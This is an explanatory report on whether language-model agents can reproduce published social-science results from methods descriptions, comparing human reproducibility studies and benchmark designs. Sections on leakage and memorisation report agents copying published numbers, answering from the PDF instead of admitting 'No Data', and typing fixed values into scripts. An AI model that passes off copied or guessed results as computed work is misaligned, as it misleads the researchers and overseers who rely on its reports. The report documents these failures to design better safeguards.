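# Can large language models reproduce published quantitative analyses from the methods description alone?

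## What reproducing an analysis from its description means, and how often people manage it

Reproducing a quantitative study means recovering its results from the same data. The simplest way is to rerun the original researchers' code. A harder way is to write new code from the published description of the methods and compare its output with the published numbers. People have long done this by hand, slowly and for few papers. Since 2023, researchers have been giving the task to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can now write and run statistical code. Whether this works matters to journals, which publish far more analyses than anyone checks, and to readers, who mostly trust that the methods described in a paper produced the results in its tables.

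### Three ways to check one study

Take an invented study. A researcher wants to know whether free school breakfasts reduce absence. Twenty of forty schools offer the breakfast, and the researcher collects records on 2,000 pupils: days absent in a year, age, sex and household income. The main tool is a linear regression, which finds the weights that best predict one variable from several others:

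days absent = a + b × breakfast + c × age + d × sex + e × income + error

The breakfast variable is 1 for a pupil whose school offers the meal and 0 for everyone else. The weight b is therefore the estimated difference in absence between pupils with and without the breakfast who are alike in age, sex and income. The paper reports its results in a regression table:

| Outcome: days absent per year | Without controls | With controls |
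|---|---|---|
| Free breakfast | −1.45 (0.52), p = 0.008 | −1.20 (0.40), p = 0.005 |
| Household income (thousands) | | −0.06 (0.02), p = 0.005 |
| Age and sex included | No | Yes |
| Observations | 2,000 | 1,874 |

The figure −1.20 is a coefficient, the estimate of b. It means that pupils with the breakfast missed 1.2 fewer days. The number in brackets is its standard error, which measures how much the coefficient would typically vary from one sample to another. Two standard errors either side of the estimate give a rough range of plausible values, here from −2.0 to −0.4. The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if the breakfast had no effect, and many fields call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The bottom row shows the number of pupils in each model, which drops from 2,000 to 1,874 because the software left out the 126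 pupils with no recorded income.

Real papers contain many more numbers than this. To test language models, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (*Read the Paper, Write the Code*, 2026) collected 48 papers in economics and political science. They counted 222 tables with 14,214 filled cells, about 300 per paper. Roughly a third of the cells were coefficients, and about four-fifths of those had a standard error.

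Suppose a colleague doubts the breakfast result. The colleague could download the replication package, which contains the data, code and instructions that authors deposit with a paper, and run the script. If the package works, the output is exactly −1.20.

The colleague could instead write new code from the methods section, without looking at the script. Suppose the section states that the researcher regressed days absent on an indicator for free breakfast, controlling for age, sex and household income, with standard errors clustered by school (adjusted for similarity among pupils at the same school), but does not mention the 126 pupils without a recorded income. A colleague who fills those gaps with the average income keeps all 2,000 pupils and gets, say, −1.27. The published description fits both this analysis and the original, and neither contains an arithmetical mistake.

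The colleague might instead doubt the analysis itself. A straight-line model is an odd choice for a count of days, so the colleague might fit a model designed for counts. Or they might leave out pupils with long illnesses. The aim is then to see whether breakfasts still appear to reduce absence under other reasonable choices, rather than to get −1.20 again.

A mismatch means something different in each case. If the original script does not return the published number, the package is incomplete, the software has changed, or the paper contains an error. If new code written from the text returns a different number, the fault may lie in the new code, the text, or the original script, and the mismatch alone is not enough to tell which. If a count model gives a weaker effect, the finding may depend on analytic choices without there being any error.

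*A framework for evaluating reproducibility and replicability in economics* (Dreber and Johannesson, 2025) reserves "reproducibility" for work on the same data and "replicability" for work on new data. Computational reproducibility means rerunning the original code, "recreate" reproducibility means recovering the results from the paper and the data without the code, and robustness reproducibility means trying other plausible analyses of the same data. A direct replication repeats the original design and analysis on a new sample, while a conceptual replication tests the same hypothesis with a different design or analysis.

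Dreber and Johannesson's 2023 discussion paper divides the "recreate" category by whether the analysis code, the dataset it was run on, or both are missing. This report is about the case in which the analyst has the data and the paper but not the code. A plainer name for this is re-implementation, and trying other defensible analysis choices can be called robustness reanalysis.

The two types can overlap. When a paper leaves a choice open, the person re-implementing the analysis has to make it, and the work starts to resemble a robustness reanalysis. For this reason, Dreber and Johannesson place one well-known project, in which several economists independently analysed the same two papers, at the intersection of the two types.

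Replication means testing a claim on new data, and a study can be reproducible but fail to replicate, or the reverse. The breakfast coefficient might be reproducible and still be a fluke of those forty schools. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 151 of 274 published claims (55.1%) produced a statistically significant result in the original direction when tested on new data. That figure doesn't measure whether the original numbers followed from the original data.

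### Working from the text

A methods section normally states where the data came from, who is in the sample, what the outcome and main explanatory variables are, which model the authors fitted, and which controls they added. It normally leaves out many small decisions needed to write the code, such as how to handle a missing income. An analysis's specification is the full set of choices that defines it, and a description is underspecified if it fits more than one specification. Some underspecification is inevitable because a methods section is too short to list every decision in the code. The replication packages that Kohler and colleagues collected averaged 5,599 lines of code.

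Missing code is a weaker reason to have language models work from the text than one might expect, because when authors don't share their code, they usually don't share their data either. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) looked for the data and code behind 600 social-science papers. Data were available for 146 papers, and 122 of those also had code. Only 24 had data without code, while 430 had neither.

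A better reason is that a rerun cannot test the written description. If the breakfast script drops every pupil from one troublesome school and the paper never mentions it, the script will still return −1.20, and the rerun will count as a success. Only someone working from the description could notice that it doesn't produce that number. Wang, Sreedhara and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility of real-world evidence studies using clinical practice data*, make a related argument about medical research. Building a patient group from health records can take thousands of lines of code, and even experienced programmers struggle to identify the scientific decisions in that code. They call re-implementation "independent reproducibility" and treat it as a measure of how clearly a paper communicates those decisions, whether or not the code is public.

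To reproduce an analysis, a language model has to do more than write text. It has to open data files, find out what the columns mean, run code and respond to the results. An agent is a model set up to do this repeatedly. In the breakfast example, an agent would list the files, open the codebook, write a regression script, get an error because the income column has a different name from the one in the paper, correct the script, run it again and record the coefficient. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, passes it the results of each action and controls when the loop ends. Claude Code from the AI company Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI are commercial scaffolds; OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent are open-source ones. A score depends on both the model and the scaffold. Kohler and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in several scaffolds and found that its performance changed considerably.

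### Human benchmarks

A model's success rate is hard to interpret without a human rate to compare it with. People have a poor record even on the easiest check, which is reproducing a paper's results with its authors' own data and code. Dreber and Johannesson describe a 1986 attempt by Dewald, Thursby and Anderson to do this for 54 papers from the *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking*. The three obtained both data and code for nine papers and reproduced two.

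The analysts in several larger projects had rather different tasks. Two of the projects belong to SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA that involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Miske and colleagues ran SCORE's reproducibility study. Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026) ran Multi100, which they report in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*. The Institute for Replication, which coordinates reproductions of social-science papers, worked with the journal *Psychological Science* on another project, and Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026) describe the outcome in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*. Wang and colleagues'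 medical project is the REPEAT Initiative. Artner and colleagues (2021) report an older psychology project in *The reproducibility of statistical results in psychological research*.

| Project | What the analysts worked from | Authors' code | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miske and colleagues | Paper and data | For some papers, not for others | Match the published result |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Article and replication package | Where the authors had shared it | Match the published result |
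| Wang and colleagues | Paper, appendices and the same health databases | Hardly ever | Match the published result without having seen it |
| Artner and colleagues | Raw data and the Method section | The Method section took its place | Match the published result |
| Aczel and colleagues | Paper, data and all available materials | Where available | Test the claim by the analyst's own best method |

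The SCORE reproducibility study is the most useful of these here because it kept separate records for papers with and without code. Its 600 papers were a stratified random sample from 62 journals in the social and behavioural sciences, published between 2009 and 2018. Analysts could attempt only the minority with usable data. They called a claim precisely reproduced if every statistic they compared, such as the coefficient, the sample size and the p-value, matched the published value. They called it approximately reproduced if every statistic fell within 15% of the original and any p-value within 0.05. The team weighted the claims so that each paper counted equally, however many claims it contributed, which is why the counts below contain fractions of papers.

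In the published version, Miske and colleagues give totals for 143 papers: 53.6% precisely reproducible and 73.5% at least approximately so. The breakdown by available material comes from the accepted manuscript, whose totals differ slightly:

| Material available | Papers | Precisely reproduced | At least approximately reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 83.2 | 75.0% | 88.1% |
| Data only, new code from the paper | 22.1 | 43.2% | 72.9% |
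| Source data only, new dataset and new code | 39.7 | 11.0% | 38.1% |

The middle row shows human re-implementation, where people had the data but not the code. Precise reproduction was 32 percentage points less common than when the code was also available, but at least approximate reproduction was only 15 points less common. So people who work from the text often get close to the published number without matching it, as the colleague did with −1.27. The row covers only about 22 papers, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide: 25.5% to 63.0% for precise reproduction and 54.8% to 89.4% for at least approximate reproduction. Papers were also not randomly assigned to the rows, so part of the gap may come from differences between authors who share only data and authors who also share code.

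In the bottom row, precise reproduction fell much more steeply, to about one paper in nine. For these papers, the authors' dataset was unavailable, but the analysts could obtain its source data, such as a public survey, and had to select the sample and build the variables themselves.

The *Psychological Science* project found a similar pattern in more recent articles, from a journal with more sharing. Sixty-seven teams followed one protocol to write reproduction reports on 64 articles from 2024 and 2025. Brodeur and colleagues report that when teams began from the authors' final analysis dataset, 58.2% of articles were fully reproducible, 32.8% partially and 9.0% not at all. When teams began from the raw data, the figures were 28.4%, 34.3% and 37.3%.

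The drop from 58.2% to 28.4% partly reflects missing files as well as difficulty. Raw data were fully available for only 46.3% of articles, and data-cleaning scripts for the same share, so a complete reconstruction was hardly possible for more than half of the articles. If every full success came from an article with complete raw data, the success rate among those articles was about 61%. This rough estimate suggests that missing files account for much of the drop. Neither 58.2% nor 28.4% is a rate for re-implementation, because the teams could use the analysis scripts, which were fully available for 70.1% of articles.

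Documentation seems to matter even when the code is available. Of the packages with a README that the teams judged clear, 87.5% were fully reproducible from the final data, compared with 48.3% of those with an unclear README and 50.0% of those with none. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the groups are small and that careful authors probably write better code and instructions.

Teams found coding errors in 43.3% of the articles and, counting reporting inconsistencies too, some problem in about 63%. Most of the problems were minor, but in about a quarter of all the articles at least one could have affected the estimates, the standard errors, statistical significance or the interpretation. This complicates scoring a re-implementation, because if a bug affected a published coefficient, an analyst who correctly follows the described method will not reproduce it.

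### Re-implementation without the code

The REPEAT Initiative comes closest to the task researchers now set for language models. Wang and colleagues took 150 published studies of medical products, all based on databases of insurance claims or patient records, and rebuilt each one from the paper, its appendices and other public material. Their analysts had access to the same databases but did not know the published findings. When a paper left out a detail, they made an informed assumption. Only 7% of the studies referred to any analytic code, and those did not give full details of software versions or options.

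The team reviewed 250 papers for completeness, and all but three required assumptions. It sorted the study details into categories such as entry criteria, exposure, outcome and follow-up. The typical paper comparing treatments required assumptions in four of six categories.

The results were nonetheless close on the whole. Most of the comparative studies reported a ratio, such as the hazard ratio, which compares how fast an outcome occurs in two groups. Dividing each original ratio by its reproduction gives 1.0 for a perfect match. The median was 1.0, and the middle half of the studies fell between 0.9 and 1.1. The full range was 0.3 to 2.1, so a few reproductions were off by a factor of two or three. The correlation between original and reproduced effects was 0.85.

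Reproductions could come close to the original effect without closely matching the original patient group. In 21% of the studies, the rebuilt group was less than half or more than twice the size of the original, yet the spread of effect ratios was similar whether the difference in group size was small or large. An effect estimate can evidently be close to the original despite considerable error in earlier steps. This is reassuring if the aim is to reach the same conclusion, but less so if a matching estimate is supposed to prove that the analyst followed the original procedure.

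One of the team's cases shows how a single undescribed change can prevent a successful reproduction. A breast cancer study used a "modified" comorbidity score, a sum of points for a patient's other illnesses, and reported that 97% of patients scored zero. The standard score gives points for cancer, and when the REPEAT analysts used it, only 12% scored zero. They later guessed that the modification was to remove the cancer points. Removing them raised the figure to 74%, still well short of 97%.

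A reproduced result can also differ from the original because the data have changed, even if the methods are described well, so the data need checking too. In a study of benzodiazepines (a class of sedative) and mortality, the reproduced death rate was 13 to 16 deaths per 100 person-years higher than the original. Between the two analyses, the database company had revised its historical records, adding older and sicker patients and more information on deaths.

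Artner and colleagues tried to reproduce 232 key statistical claims from 46 articles published in 2012 in three American Psychological Association journals. They used raw data that the articles' authors had supplied and followed the Method sections closely. For each claim, they tried to recompute the test statistic, its degrees of freedom (roughly, the amount of independent information behind the test) and the p-value. They succeeded for 163 claims, or 70%.

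Eighteen of those successes came only when the team departed from what the article described. Without them the rate is 145 of 232, or 62.5%, which is a better measure of whether the description suffices. The eighteen cases also show why it matters whether the analyst can see the answer, since someone who knows the published statistic can try variants until one produces it. The REPEAT analysts could not do this, which makes their agreement with the originals more impressive than the percentages alone suggest.

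Reproduction rates can be far lower where the findings are in dispute. Dreber and Johannesson describe 2022 work by Black and colleagues on a field experiment with restrictions on short selling (betting that a share price will fall). More than 60 papers had used the experiment to report indirect effects, on matters as remote as workplace safety. Black and colleagues tried to recreate four prominent ones as closely as possible. Depending on the paper, between 0% and 9% of the statistically significant results were significant again in the same direction. Four papers from one disputed literature can't establish a typical reproduction rate.

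### Why Multi100 measures something else

The best-known human figures come from Multi100, and they are easy to misread because they come from robustness reanalysis rather than reproduction. Aczel and colleagues chose one claim from each of 100 studies and gave it to at least five analysts. In all, 457 analysts completed 504 reanalyses. They received the original article and all the available materials, so they could in principle have copied the original method, but the instructions asked them to use their own judgement about how best to test the claim.

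To compare results from different statistical tests, the project converted them where possible to Cohen's d, which measures effect size in standard deviations. If days absent in the breakfast study had a standard deviation of 6, the 1.2-day effect would be a d of 0.2. The project counted two results as the same if they differed by no more than 0.05, or 0.3 days in this example. By that standard, 34% of the reanalyses matched the original. With a tolerance of 0.20, 57% did, but an estimate of zero would then count as matching an effect as small as the breakfast one.

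The reanalyses matched the original conclusions more often than the original numbers. In 74% of them the analyst reached the original conclusion, in 24% the result was null or inconclusive, and in 2% it pointed the other way. Only 34 of the 100 claims were supported by every analyst. That share was higher for experiments (47%) than for observational studies (27%), where analysts have more ways to choose a sample and controls. Analysts' self-rated statistical expertise made no visible difference.

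Irreproducible original results do not explain much of this spread. Before the reanalysis began, Aczel and colleagues dropped any paper that had failed a reproduction attempt using the original specification. Nobody had attempted this for nine of the 100 studies, but for most of the sample someone had already recovered the published result from the data. The 34% match rate mainly reflects competent analysts' freedom to choose their own methods, along with any mistakes they made. It is weak evidence of how often they would succeed if told to follow the paper.

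At least one study of language models nevertheless uses Multi100 as its human benchmark, because it offers several human answers to the same question. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) make this comparison and rightly warn that a model whose result is closer to the published effect than the human analysts' results may simply have followed the paper more closely.

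## Deciding what the model may see and keeping the published answers out

A paper contains its results as well as its methods, so a model given the PDF of the breakfast study can return the figure −1.20 without fitting a regression. In early versions of Kohler and colleagues' setup, agents that could see the published results often copied them. Separating the methods from the results takes some work, because authors often put the details of a regression in the notes under the table of results.

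Like a human analyst, an agent that has the published answer can also tune its analysis by changing the sample or controls until the code prints −1.20. Copying and tuning both depend on leakage, meaning any route by which the published results or code reach the model during the test.

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) measures how readily agents copy published answers. Its benchmark, SocSci-Repro-Bench, has 221 questions about the results of 54 papers, which agents normally answer by running the original authors' code on anonymised files. For ten of the questions the necessary data are missing, so the right answer is "No Data". Claude Code gave that answer every time when it had only the files, but in only 19 of 30 attempts (63.3%) when it also had the paper's PDF. Otherwise it tended to report the number it expected from the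 paper, although its standard instructions were to answer strictly from the replicated outputs. Codex's accuracy on these questions fell less, from 100% to 90%.

### A summary without the numbers

Kohler and colleagues therefore gave their agents neither the paper nor its code. They started from 109 papers in the records of the Institute for Replication and kept the 59 that the institute had classed as fully reproducible with the authors' code. Of these, 54 had data for all or part of the analysis, and 48 of those had tables that software could extract. Of the 48 papers, 29 come from economics journals and 19 from political science journals. Most are from 2021 and 2022.

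Starting with reproducible papers rules out the possibility that a mismatch occurred because the original data and code never produced the published number.

For each paper, a language model reads the whole PDF and writes a description of the methods, covering the research question, the setting, the data and the cleaning steps. For each table, the description also gives the caption, the row and column labels, any restrictions on the sample and the regression formula. The instructions forbid coefficients, standard errors, p-values, significance stars and any statement about the direction or size of an effect. The team also checked the table descriptions for numerals. For the breakfast study, the description would set out the regression but not mention that absence was lower in schools with the breakfast.

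The published tables go through a separate step. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, reads images of the pages and records every number. One copy of each table becomes the answer key. In the other copy, the team removes the values and the significance stars, which leaves a form for the agent to fill in. The breakfast table would look roughly like this:

| Outcome: days absent per year | Without controls | With controls |
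|---|---|---|
| Free breakfast | XXX (XXX), p = XXX | XXX (XXX), p = XXX |
| Household income (thousands) | | XXX (XXX), p = XXX |
| Age and sex included | No | Yes |
| Observations | XXX | XXX |

An error in the answer key would make a correct reproduction look wrong, so the team checked 24 tables from five papers by hand. The model had copied every upright table perfectly but made occasional small errors, in the second or third decimal place, in tables printed sideways or running over several pages. About 8% of all tables were left out of the analysis because of extraction problems.

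GPT-5-mini also chooses the data files from the replication package. It is instructed to take the least processed version available, because a cleaned file can reveal decisions that the text leaves out. If the breakfast researcher's final dataset has 1,874 rows, an agent that receives it has the right sample without deciding how to handle missing incomes. Some authors deposit only the cleaned file, so this safeguard isn't always available.

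The agent then works in a folder containing its instructions, the methods description, the blank tables and a link to the data. It writes one Python script per table. It may not open files elsewhere on the computer or look online for the paper, its results or its code.

Two audits check whether the agent followed these rules. The first covers what the agent opened. A program searches the run's log for every file path and web address and marks each as allowed or forbidden. GPT-5.4-mini also reads the log and rates the run on a scale from clean to severe violation. The model raised too many false alarms, so the team manually checked the runs it rated severe and repeated any where they found a real breach.

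In the second audit, GPT-5.4-mini reads the agent's scripts and flags any reported statistic that was typed in as a fixed number rather than computed from the data. A script that sets the breakfast coefficient to −1.20 would fail. The audit rated 293 runs as clean and 42 as not clean. The clean runs had an average grade of 3.03 on a scale from 0 to 5, and the others averaged 2.55.

If agents had been typing in answers they remembered, the second group should have scored higher. Its lower average fits better with agents entering plausible numbers in cells they could not compute. This is weak evidence, though, because a difficult paper could lead to both more typed-in numbers and worse grades. Kohler and colleagues warn that the comparison does not establish how typing in numbers affected individual results.

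### How strict this is

This is much stricter than handing over the PDF, but it doesn't quite test the methods section alone, because the model that writes the description draws on the entire paper, including table notes and appendices. It is told to name every control variable, follow up every cross-reference and write out the regression equation even when the paper describes the model only in prose. The blank tables also give hints. In the breakfast example, they show that income is in thousands and that there are two regressions, one with controls and one without, even if the methods section mentions only the second.

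The task is more accurately called re-implementation from everything in the paper except the results. A human analyst would have the same material, so the extra material matters mainly for claims about methods sections in particular. It may also help little. When Kohler and colleagues gave two agents a looser prose summary of ten papers, with the same blank tables, grades fell by about a third of a step on average, within the variation between repeated runs.

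The methods description still reveals some information about the results. The instructions for writing it allow sample sizes and call for the expected size of any restricted sample. About 12% of the cells in the published tables are numbers of observations, so the description may sometimes contain a figure the agent is later graded on. A sample size can also reveal a decision that the text doesn't state. An agent that reads "N = 1,874" and finds 2,000 pupils in the file can work out that the researcher dropped the 126 without a recorded income, a decision the breakfast paper failed to report.

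The agent also learns the paper's title. One of the 48 papers is called "Decentralization Can Increase Cooperation Among Public Officials", which leaves little doubt about the sign of the main effect. Titles can't explain much of the overall performance, because the average paper in the sample has 107 coefficients and a title reveals the signs of one or two at most.

The isolation is weaker than the masking. The original code and the PDF stayed on the same computer, outside the agent's folder, and the team blocked web access through the scaffolds' settings "to the extent possible". The design relies on instructions and settings to discourage a breach and on audits to find one afterwards. A separate machine holding only the permitted files would have prevented an agent from opening the originals, and this seems compatible with masking.

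The choice of papers limits how far the scores generalize to the wider literature. Only 59 of the 109 papers passed the first filter, and authors whose packages run without trouble may also describe their methods more carefully. Every author in this sample had also shared working code, whereas the SCORE study included 22 or so papers whose authors had shared data but no code. Comparing the agents' success rate with the human one would therefore mix differences in the analysts' ability with differences in the papers' quality.

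### Designs that show the whole paper

In Holtdirk and colleagues' simpler approach, the agent receives the data, the full paper and a focal claim, which is the single empirical statement it has to test. The paper's tables are provided as text files and its figures as images. The instructions forbid copying a test statistic from the paper and require one produced by code the agent has run on the data. Each attempt takes place in a new, isolated computing environment without the original authors' code. The team also read the agents' written reasoning and found no sign of copying.

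A rule against copying does not prevent agents from tuning an analysis towards the published numbers, but another of the team's experiments suggests that they did little of this. When the agents saw only the title and abstract, without the results tables, 22% of studies came within 0.05 of the original effect size, compared with 24% when they saw the full paper. Hiding the tables should have made a larger difference if the agents had been tuning towards the numbers in them. However, some abstracts report results, and the model could use anything it remembered from training in both conditions.

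The claim also reveals the direction of the published result, as when an agent is asked to test whether free breakfasts reduce absence. Kohler and colleagues withheld the direction unless the paper's title revealed it. Reaching the original conclusion is therefore less demanding when the agent is given the claim. The wording of the task seems to matter only a little. Holtdirk and colleagues' agent reached the original conclusion in 82% of studies when told to expect the claim to hold up and in 77% when told to be sceptical.

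Wording mattered more in SocSci-Repro-Bench, where Alizadeh and colleagues gave agents the PDF and asked them to select the results closest to those in the paper. With this request, Codex correctly answered "No Data" in 60% of attempts, down from 90% with the PDF and ordinary instructions. Claude Code's rate had already dropped to 63.3% with the PDF and ordinary instructions, and was 70% with this request. These differences are imprecise because there were ten questions with three attempts at each, but they make it hard to rely on an instruction to stop agents from using the published answers.

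The third design deliberately shows the agent the published results. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) studies replication, so its agents test each claim on new data. The benchmark has 39 studies for which human teams had already run replications as part of SCORE. The agent gets the original PDF and a focal claim. It first records 24 pieces of information about the study, including the original results, and searches the web for suitable new data. Whatever it finds, it then receives the data that the human team used and loses its internet access. It also receives analysis code in one setting, but must write its own in the other. Finally, it decides whether the replication succeeded, meaning that the new effect is statistically significant and has the same pattern as the original.

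Kohler and colleagues object that even without the code, these agents can see the answers they are trying to replicate. The objection has less force here than in a reproduction test, because the correct answer depends on the new data. The human teams found that 20 of the 39 claims met the criterion, so an agent that trusted every paper would be right 51% of the time. According to the Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks*, the failed replications are included so that agents have to recognise when a result does not hold. GPT-5 agreed with the human teams on 30 of the 39 claims when it had the code, so it was not just repeating the papers' conclusions. In this design, the damaging leak would be the human team's replication report rather than the original paper.

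| | Kohler and colleagues | Holtdirk and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text the agent reads | Methods description and blank tables | Claim and full paper, with reduced versions for comparison | Claim and full paper | No paper in the main test |
| Published results visible | Removed, apart from some sample sizes | Yes, except in the abstract-only version | Yes | No, except when the team adds the PDF |
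| Analysis code | No | No | In one of two settings | Yes |
| Data | Original, as little processed as possible | Original, or from a replication where the original was unavailable | New | Original |
| Paper's identity | Title given | Title given | Visible in the PDF | Removed |
| Correct answer | Published numbers | Published effect size and conclusion | Human team's verdict on the new data | Published result that the code reproduces |
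| Main protection | Masking, closed folder and audits | Instruction not to copy | New data | Anonymised files |

Only the first two columns describe re-implementation from original data, and for Holtdirk and colleagues this is true only of the studies whose original data were available. Kohler and colleagues' design is the only one of the four that tests whether an agent that cannot see the published numbers can reproduce them from the description.

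### What the model may remember

None of these barriers affects what a model learned in training. The text and code it was trained on may include the paper being tested, its working-paper versions and its replication package. This kind of leakage, called memorisation, could affect all 48 papers in Kohler and colleagues' main sample, because they appeared well before the models' training cutoff, the date at which the training data end.

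To test for memorization, the team had Claude Code and Codex re-implement ten further papers from the *Economic Journal*. Five were published before August 2025, the cutoff the team gives for GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and five after. The newer papers received slightly better grades, and neither agent showed a statistically significant difference between the groups. If the agents had relied heavily on memory, the newer papers should have received lower grades.

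With five papers on each side, this test can detect only a large effect. One unusually clear or vague paper could move a group's average enough to hide a moderate benefit from memory. Economics papers also tend to circulate as working papers long before a journal publishes them, so a paper published in late 2025 may have been online, with its numbers, when the developers collected the training data. Kohler and colleagues add that the comparison cannot rule out exposure during training stages after pretraining.

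They also argue that memory would be hard to exploit, because an agent would have to turn remembered results into working code, usually in a different programming language from the original. None of the packages was mainly in Python. This argument is reasonable for remembered code but less convincing for remembered numbers. An agent that recalls −1.20 can try one specification after another until its code produces that number. Neither audit would catch this, because the agent doesn't open a forbidden file or type in a result.

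Alizadeh and colleagues made a similar before-and-after comparison with more papers. Claude Code answered 93.3% of questions correctly for papers from before its cutoff and 96.2% for later ones, while Codex scored 62.9% and 62.5%. Alizadeh and colleagues put the cutoff at April 2025 for Claude Code, which ran Claude Opus 4.6, and at May 2024 for Codex, which ran GPT-5.3-Codex, but Kohler and colleagues give August 2025 for both models. If the later date is right, many of the papers in the "after" group could have been in the training data, because only six of the 54 came out after August 2025. The agents also had the papers' original code and could get the answers by running it, so they needed memory less than an agent working from a description would.

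To test recall, Holtdirk and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the reference and focal claim for each of their 180 papers, but no data, and asked for whatever it could recall about the result. The model reported that it recognized 14 of the papers, but it did not give an effect size within 0.20 of the published one for any of them.

This makes it unlikely that the model could recite effect sizes on request. But its instructions were to write "unknown" rather than guess, so the test would have missed a vague memory. Random guesses at small effects might well have landed within 0.20 for one or two of the 14, which suggests that the model often gave no figure at all. The test also covers only one of the study's three models. The other two, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1, recovered the original effect sizes somewhat more often and might have memorized more.

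Holtdirk and colleagues found similar reproduction rates for studies with and without public analysis code, which counts against the idea that the agents relied on remembered scripts. They accept that earlier exposure could still help, for example by making it easier to interpret a claim or choose a suitable model. A recall test cannot detect that kind of help.

The third approach tests whether an agent recognises a paper from its files. For SocSci-Repro-Bench, research assistants removed names, titles and other identifying details from the code and data, and Claude Code searched for anything they had missed. The agents then had to give the title, authors, journal and year of each paper. Claude Code got all four right for six of the 54 papers (11.1%). It got the year right most often (48.1%) and the title least often (18.5%). Codex never got all four right and mostly answered that it did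 not know.

An agent that can't identify the paper it is working on is unlikely to be recalling that paper's results from memory. It might still have memorized fragments of the code without connecting them to a title. The finding also does not carry over to designs that reveal the title, such as those used by Kohler and colleagues and by Holtdirk and colleagues.

A further experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues suggests that agents can score higher when they can identify the paper. The team ran Claude Code and Codex on the 28 social-science papers in CORE-Bench, an older benchmark in which agents rerun the authors' code. With titles and authors' names visible, both agents answered every question correctly. After the team removed the names, Claude Code's score fell to 88.9% and Codex's to 76.5%. The team concludes that the agents had been retrieving or inferring some answers instead of computing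 them.

Codex failed to complete 16.7% of the tasks after anonymisation, compared with none before. Editing names and paths in someone else's code can break it, which may explain the failures. Alternatively, the code may have been failing all along, with the agent supplying an answer from memory whenever it recognised the paper. We cannot tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

Altering the data would show more clearly whether an agent calculated its answer or remembered it. Adding two days of absence to the record of every pupil with the free breakfast would move the correct coefficient from −1.20 to 0.80. An agent that still reported −1.20 could not have got it by applying the described method to the altered file.

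## Turning a methods section into an analysis plan

An agent with a methods description and a data file has to work out what to compute. Some systems leave this to the coding step. Holtdirk and colleagues, for example, told their agents to commit to one reasonable analysis and run it. Other systems have a language model first write an analysis plan that lists the data sources, the rules for inclusion in the sample, the variables, the statistical model and any assumptions. A person can check this plan before any code is written, and the plan can separate what the authors wrote from what the language model guessed.

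### A plan for one paragraph

Suppose the methods section of the breakfast study reads as follows:

> We use the education authority's records on 2,000 pupils at forty primary schools, twenty of which offered free breakfasts. We regress days absent in the school year on an indicator for free breakfast, controlling for age, sex and household income. We cluster standard errors by school.

The data come in two files, one with a row for each pupil and the other with a row for each school. An analyst who compares the paragraph with the columns in those files could write this plan:

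| Part of the analysis | Stated in the paragraph | Found in the files | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 2,000 pupils at forty schools | 2,000 pupils, with the school each attended in September and in July | Which school counts for a pupil who moved |
| Outcome | Days absent in the school year | Authorised and unauthorised absences, in half-days | Whether to count both kinds |
| Breakfast | An indicator; twenty schools | The date each school's breakfasts began | Whether a school that began in January counts |
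| Age | Control | Date of birth | When to measure age, and whether to round it to whole years |
| Sex | Control | Coded 1 or 2 | Nothing that affects the other estimates |
| Household income | Control | Annual income, blank for 126 pupils | What to do with the blanks, and whether to take logarithms |
| Model | A regression | | Whether it is linear or designed for counts |
| Standard errors | Clustered by school | School number | Whether to correct for having only forty schools |

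A reader of the paragraph alone might notice the last two gaps, but most of the others appear only when the analyst opens the files. For example, the files have two columns for "days absent", which sounds like a single number in the paragraph.

Some of the open points have answers elsewhere. The row label "Household income (thousands)" in the blank results table rules out a log transformation of income. If only seventeen schools had started their breakfasts by September, the paragraph's figure of twenty suggests that the researcher included schools that started later. But nothing in the paragraph settles which absences to count or how to treat missing incomes. The plan should give a provisional choice for each and label it as a guess, because another choice could change the coefficient.

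### GPT-4's plans in 2023

Liang, Badea and colleagues (2024) tested an early version of this step in *Can GPT-4 Replicate Empirical Software Engineering Research?* In 2023 they gave GPT-4 the methods sections of seven papers on how programmers work, each section about a page long. One paper examined whether a file's position in a code review affects how many comments it receives.

GPT-4 first listed the assumptions behind each method. It then divided the method into modules, each with a description, inputs, outputs and the matching passage from the paper. Finally, it wrote Python code for each module. It produced 111 assumptions and seven plans, with 23 modules in total.

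The plans were for applying the methods to new data, which is replication rather than reproduction. Fourteen people with experience of software engineering research rated the assumptions and plans, but nobody scored the output against the papers' published numbers. Each rater assessed two papers and had about 25 minutes for each.

| What the raters judged | Number of ratings | Favourable |
|---|---|---|
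| Assumption at least partly correct | 367 | 86% |
| Assumption relevant to repeating the analysis | 367 | 46% |
| Assumption insightful | 367 | 31% |
| Whole plan at least partly correct | 27 | 89% |
| Module at least partly correct | 87 | 72% |
| Module descriptive enough to follow | 87 | 38% |

Most of the 89% for whole plans comes from plans rated only partly usable. Raters gave three points to a plan that was ready to use and two to one that was partly usable, and the average was 2.1. That implies that only about six of the 27 ratings were for a plan ready to use.

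Fewer assumptions were insightful than correct because many of the correct ones were obvious. For example, GPT-4 listed the assumption that a pull request (a proposed change to a program) shows how many lines of code changed, which one rater compared to assuming that a computer is electronic. It did better with the code review paper, where it pointed out that reviewers' expertise and the complexity of a change might also affect the number of comments. One rater had to go back to the paper to confirm that this point wasn't already in it.

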